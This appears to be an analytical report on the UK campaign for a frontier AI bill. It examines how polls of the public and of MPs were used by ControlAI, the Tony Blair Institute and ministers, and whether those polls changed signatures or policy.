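On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other select committees. He said that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems might build their successors without human control. Two days earlier, he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their research. *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026), a Press Association story published two days after the hearing, reported that Narayan had suggested he was worried about this risk. This did not exactly contradict Narayan's September remarks, since a person can worry about something they think improbable, but he was now giving the risk more prominence after recently criticising doomerism.

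Burnham said in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under its four principles, people could detect and stop AI that was going wrong, developers would be open about risks, independent experts could check their work, and governments would keep AI away from those who would misuse it. The September letter had asked him to use the presidency to pursue a ban. His principles would instead allow companies to build superintelligence if people could remain in control of it, which the letter's signatories believe nobody can currently guarantee.

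Burnham did not promise a frontier AI bill. The only legislation mentioned in his office's account is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which the government would add a commitment to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, so the arrangement remained voluntary. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves room for a bill, but he gave no date or details.

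Ministers have argued that they can close gaps in the law quickly once they know where the gaps are. But in a letter to Burnham, the institute's leaders wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only when it was already under way, as Self reported. Even a short government bill usually takes months to pass, so ministers who wait for that evidence may not have a law in time.

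## How poll results were used in the campaign for a frontier AI bill

Campaigners for a frontier AI bill have made little public use of surveys of MPs. They have relied mainly on lists of supporters, experts' warnings and polls of the public, especially one that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025. There is no good evidence that any of these polls changed a vote, a signature or a policy, although a poll could have influenced unrecorded private conversations.

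### What a survey of MPs could do for a campaign

A campaign group could use a survey to show that MPs know too little about AI and need briefing. The group could also use one to reassure a nervous MP that many colleagues agree, or to tell ministers that a bill would probably pass.

Only the argument about briefing has a documented example, from a group that was not campaigning for a bill. Appraise opened its page on the 2023 YouGov survey with the finding that 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for society. As far as the published paraphrases show, that was a fair account of the question. Reporters gave more attention to the finding that 6% were confident in regulators' skills, which UKTN called a blow to Rishi Sunak. His government kept its plan to rely on existing regulators. In February 2024, it accepted that highly capable systems would eventually need binding rules.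 It had by then hosted the Bletchley summit and set up the AI Safety Institute, and either is more likely than the survey to have led to this.

ControlAI has used names and head counts to show MPs that their colleagues agree. On its page about its work in Westminster, for example, it advertises that more than ten MPs supported the "kill switch" amendment of March 2026 (ControlAI). One advantage of names over percentages is that a hesitant MP can ask a colleague why they signed. But a good survey might have shown that many more MPs agreed with ControlAI's statement than the about 46 who had signed it by May 2026.

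Those 46 names could not show ministers that a bill would pass, and there is no public example of a campaigner using a survey to do so. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office, which gave it at least one opportunity, but neither side has published what was said.

The consultancy Teneo has instead used research on MPs to find out what persuades them. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) tested arguments in favour of AI on the public and on politicians. One argument raised public support for AI from 45% to 56% and was also the most persuasive with MPs. Teneo gives no figure for MPs alongside that finding, so the argument may have persuaded many of them or only slightly more than the others did. The result is useful to companies seeking support in Parliament, but it doesn't show whether MPs want a frontier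 AI bill.

Teneo also polled technology professionals. *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'*, Hale's article for TechRadar, reported that most tech workers were unsure whether MPs understood what AI does. This result reflects tech workers' opinion of MPs and doesn't measure what MPs know. These professionals may not be good judges of politicians, since fewer than 2% of them could pick out more than half of the arguments that worked best with the public or politicians.

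### The claim that most lawmakers had not heard of superintelligence

In December 2025 Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said that "most lawmakers still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers". The California Insider article that quoted him contains no survey data or other evidence for this claim.

The nearest published evidence is García Martínez's estimate that most of the parliamentarians she had briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI in general. She later wrote in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that "many" lawmakers had been unfamiliar with superintelligence a year earlier, which is a more cautious claim than Miotti's and probably a safer one.

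Miotti may well have been right, but the claim was also convenient for ControlAI. It made the group's briefings look necessary, and it would explain why hundreds of MPs had not signed without implying that they had rejected the campaign, since they might never have heard of superintelligence.

The same article was also corrected for stating that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed ControlAI's global campaign. ControlAI's campaign page mentioned them only as signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, which another organisation had published.

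### ControlAI's poll of the public, January 2025

YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. ControlAI gave the results first to TIME, which published them on 6 February in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025). World leaders and technology executives met in Paris to discuss AI the following week. ControlAI released the poll with its campaign statement, which 16 parliamentarians had already signed.

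Perrigo's article and ControlAI's summary both paraphrase the questions, and the paraphrases differ.

| Support | ControlAI's summary | TIME |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | A safety regime for AI development | A law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release |
| 75% | Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | Laws explicitly prohibiting the development of AI that can escape its environment |
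| 74% | Empowering the AI Safety Institute as a regulator | Labour's pledge to put the institute into law, with power to act as a regulator |
| 63% | Prohibiting AI that could recursively self-improve | Prohibiting the creation of AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful |
| 60% | Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | Outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models |

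The paraphrases differ most on the 87% result. A "safety regime" might require only an annual report, but in TIME's version developers must prove that a system is safe. Applied strictly, that rule could stop companies from releasing much more capable systems, since the AI Security Institute's leaders see no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for them. Some respondents may have wanted to block such releases, while others may have imagined something like a vehicle safety test. YouGov's full tables, which British Polling Council rules require it to make available, would show which paraphrase is closer to the question.

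The 74% result has a similar problem. Parliament could put the institute into law without making it a regulator, and a respondent might have supported only the first step.

The headline at the top of TIME's article is about the public wanting stricter rules than the government does, while the one in the page's metadata is "Exclusive: Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI". The discussion site Slashdot also led with the ban, under the headline *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. "Most" is accurate, since the margin of error on 60% in a sample this large is only about two points. "Brits Want to Ban" is looser, because two in five respondents did not support a ban. The contrast with the government was fair on the ban, which ministers had never proposed, but less fair on the institute, which ministers were still saying they intended to make a statutory body.

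ControlAI called the results a "public mandate" for targeted regulation. Miotti told Perrigo that the public wanted the government to keep its promises, and that people wanted "systems that help them, not systems that replace them". The poll supports Miotti's first claim reasonably well, but none of the results in the article or in ControlAI's summary covers the second.

"Mandate" also implies that people have thought about the subject and care about it. When Ipsos surveyed the public four months later for the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, 65% of adults said they knew only a little or nothing about AI. ControlAI's mailing list suggests that few people feel strongly enough to act. According to lgonza and a co-author, it had more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK, and the British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails to politicians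 and journalists. That is a respectable number for a small organisation, but 60% of UK adults is tens of millions of people. An MP could reasonably conclude that most voters would accept strict rules on AI, but that few would base their vote on the issue.

### From briefings to Hansard

ControlAI's staff used the poll in their meetings with parliamentarians. García Martínez reasoned that MPs with too many subjects to follow would pay more attention to one that mattered to their constituents. She singles out the 87% support for proof of safety and 79% support for creating a UK AI regulator. She does not mention the 60% support for a ban, which would have gone further than the statement she was asking people to sign. She found some policymakers more "poll-sensitive" than others. She also used the AI Policy Institute's polls of Americans, though these don't measure what British MPs' constituents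 think.

Nobody cited ControlAI's poll, or any other survey of MPs, in the 10 December 2025 Commons debate on AI safety. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025) contains two claims about public support for regulation, both from MPs who wanted an AI bill.

Anneliese Dodds cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 72% of people said that proper regulation would make them feel more at ease with AI. She gave no date, sample size or question, which is normal in a three-minute speech. She used the figure to show "public demand for regulation", which goes a little further than the finding as she described it, because people who would be more comfortable with regulated AI may not be demanding regulation. The figure also concerned AI in general, including hiring software and medical tools, while the bill she asked for would have covered frontier models.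 No speaker used another figure attributed to the Ada Lovelace Institute around that time, 89% support for an independent AI regulator.

Shockat Adam told the House that four in five Americans had supported a Californian bill to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from AI, but that intense lobbying had stopped it. He did not name the pollster. He used the figure to warn that public support may not be enough to pass a law, and an American example was reasonable for that purpose.

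Peers who worked with ControlAI mostly quoted experts. In his speech on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax cited the extinction statement and an estimate by the head of Anthropic of the chance that AI destroys humanity (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support. He quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, and reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if others did the same.

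One speaker in Hunt's debate, Lord Strasburger, cited a survey of AI researchers. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he said that a majority in 2022 had given at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would cause an outcome as bad as human extinction. He did not name the survey or say how many researchers had answered. García Martínez likewise found in her meetings that the names on the extinction statement were her most useful evidence. A peer who wants to persuade colleagues that AI could be catastrophic needs the opinion of people who understand AI, which a poll of the public does not provide.

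### Polls in the case for faster adoption

The Tony Blair Institute also found that the public was worried about AI. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults for the institute between 30 May and 4 June 2025. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) reports that 39% saw AI more as a risk to the economy and 20% more as an opportunity. Lack of trust was the most common barrier to using AI, mentioned by 38% of respondents. ControlAI had treated public worry as a mandate for ministers to act, whereas the institute called the gap between public attitudes and the government's plans "a serious problem" because people who distrust AI may refuse to use it, which would hurt growth.

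The report argues, in part, that people who use AI like it more. Only 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who never used it. This does not prove that using AI makes people less worried, since people who already distrust it have good reason to avoid it. The report accepts that the influence probably runs both ways. It also says that marketing alone won't build trust, and calls for better evidence that AI systems work in public services.

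The report supports some regulation. It calls Britain's reliance on sector regulators "sound", but asks ministers to close gaps in existing law and mentions the government's ambition to deal with the safety of frontier models. It warns that poorly informed attitudes could lead to laws that are too lax or too restrictive, and cites Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima disaster as an example of overly restrictive policy. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, presented the report as a call for governments to improve attitudes as well as make AI safe.

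The regulatory news service MLex reported the result under the headline *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (2025). The headline is roughly accurate, since 39% of adults saw AI as an economic risk and 20% took the opposite view, but it leaves out the 41% who chose neither. MLex also reported that 59% of the public saw AI as a risk to national security, a result that would have suited ControlAI. Campaigners for a frontier AI bill and supporters of faster adoption could both have quoted the survey accurately.

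### Whether any poll made a difference

No poll can have changed a Commons vote on a frontier AI bill, because MPs have never held one.

The dates of the signatures give a rough test of whether the poll led people to sign. ControlAI had 16 signatories when TIME published the poll on 6 February 2025. Publication cannot have persuaded them, although ControlAI might have shown some of them the results privately in the three weeks after fieldwork. By mid-May, 14 weeks after publication, it had roughly 25 signatories. It then gained about 60 more by early November, nearly four times as many per week. If the poll had been decisive, more people should have signed soon after it came out.

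The share of people who signed after a briefing also rose, from about one in three in May 2025 to nearly one in two a year later. García Martínez used the poll before and after this rise, so the poll cannot easily explain it. Introductions from colleagues who had already signed are a better explanation. The poll may still have helped in individual meetings. ControlAI could have tested this by showing the poll in a random half of its briefings, but with 70 meetings in each half, only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more would have been clearly distinguishable from chance.

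Most of the evidence suggests that the polls did not affect policy. About six months after YouGov found 74% support for making the AI Security Institute a regulator, an MP asked whether it would get statutory powers, and Clark restated the existing policy of regulating most AI at the point of use. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. Ministers did later argue for closing particular gaps in the law, as the report on the Tony Blair Institute's survey had recommended, but this may not reflect the survey's influence. They already preferred sector regulators, and the government had published its plan to expand the use of AI in January 2025, months before the survey.

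Ministers also heard from companies far more often than from campaigners. lgonza and a co-author searched official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all organisations outside the industry had 28 in total. Both writers are close to ControlAI, and they acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Even so, the poll was only one of many influences on a minister who met companies several times a week.

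By September 2026 the experts' warnings were getting much more attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed more than 110 million times. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also reported that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, warned that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence built without better safety methods.

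More than 70 MPs and peers published their letter supporting Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence on 11 September. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of a Guardian report, noted that the letter followed these warnings. The warnings may well have encouraged some people to sign, and are a more plausible cause than a poll from 20 months earlier. They can't explain the bill itself, because ControlAI had published a full draft by May.

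On 10 September, during the same week, YouGov asked the public whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This does not measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably call it realistic. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its results to that week's warnings. YouGov asked the question only a day before the letter, so most of the signatories had probably already agreed to sign. The warnings could easily have caused both the rise in public worry and some of the signatures, even if no MP had seen a poll.

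The government's position on the bill did not change between 8 September, when Figueiredo (2026) reported it, and the reply to the letter, which Stan reported a week later. When Burnham spoke more urgently about AI in November, he quoted the AI Security Institute's scientists.

Even a much larger parliamentary revolt would not show whether polls influence MPs. lgonza and a co-author describe the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership that began in March 2011. YouGov had found 61% public support for a referendum before the campaign started, and in October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party managers to vote for one. But the campaign also had a sympathetic press, and many of those MPs had opposed the EU for years. The poll may have made them feel safer rebelling without being their reason for doing so.
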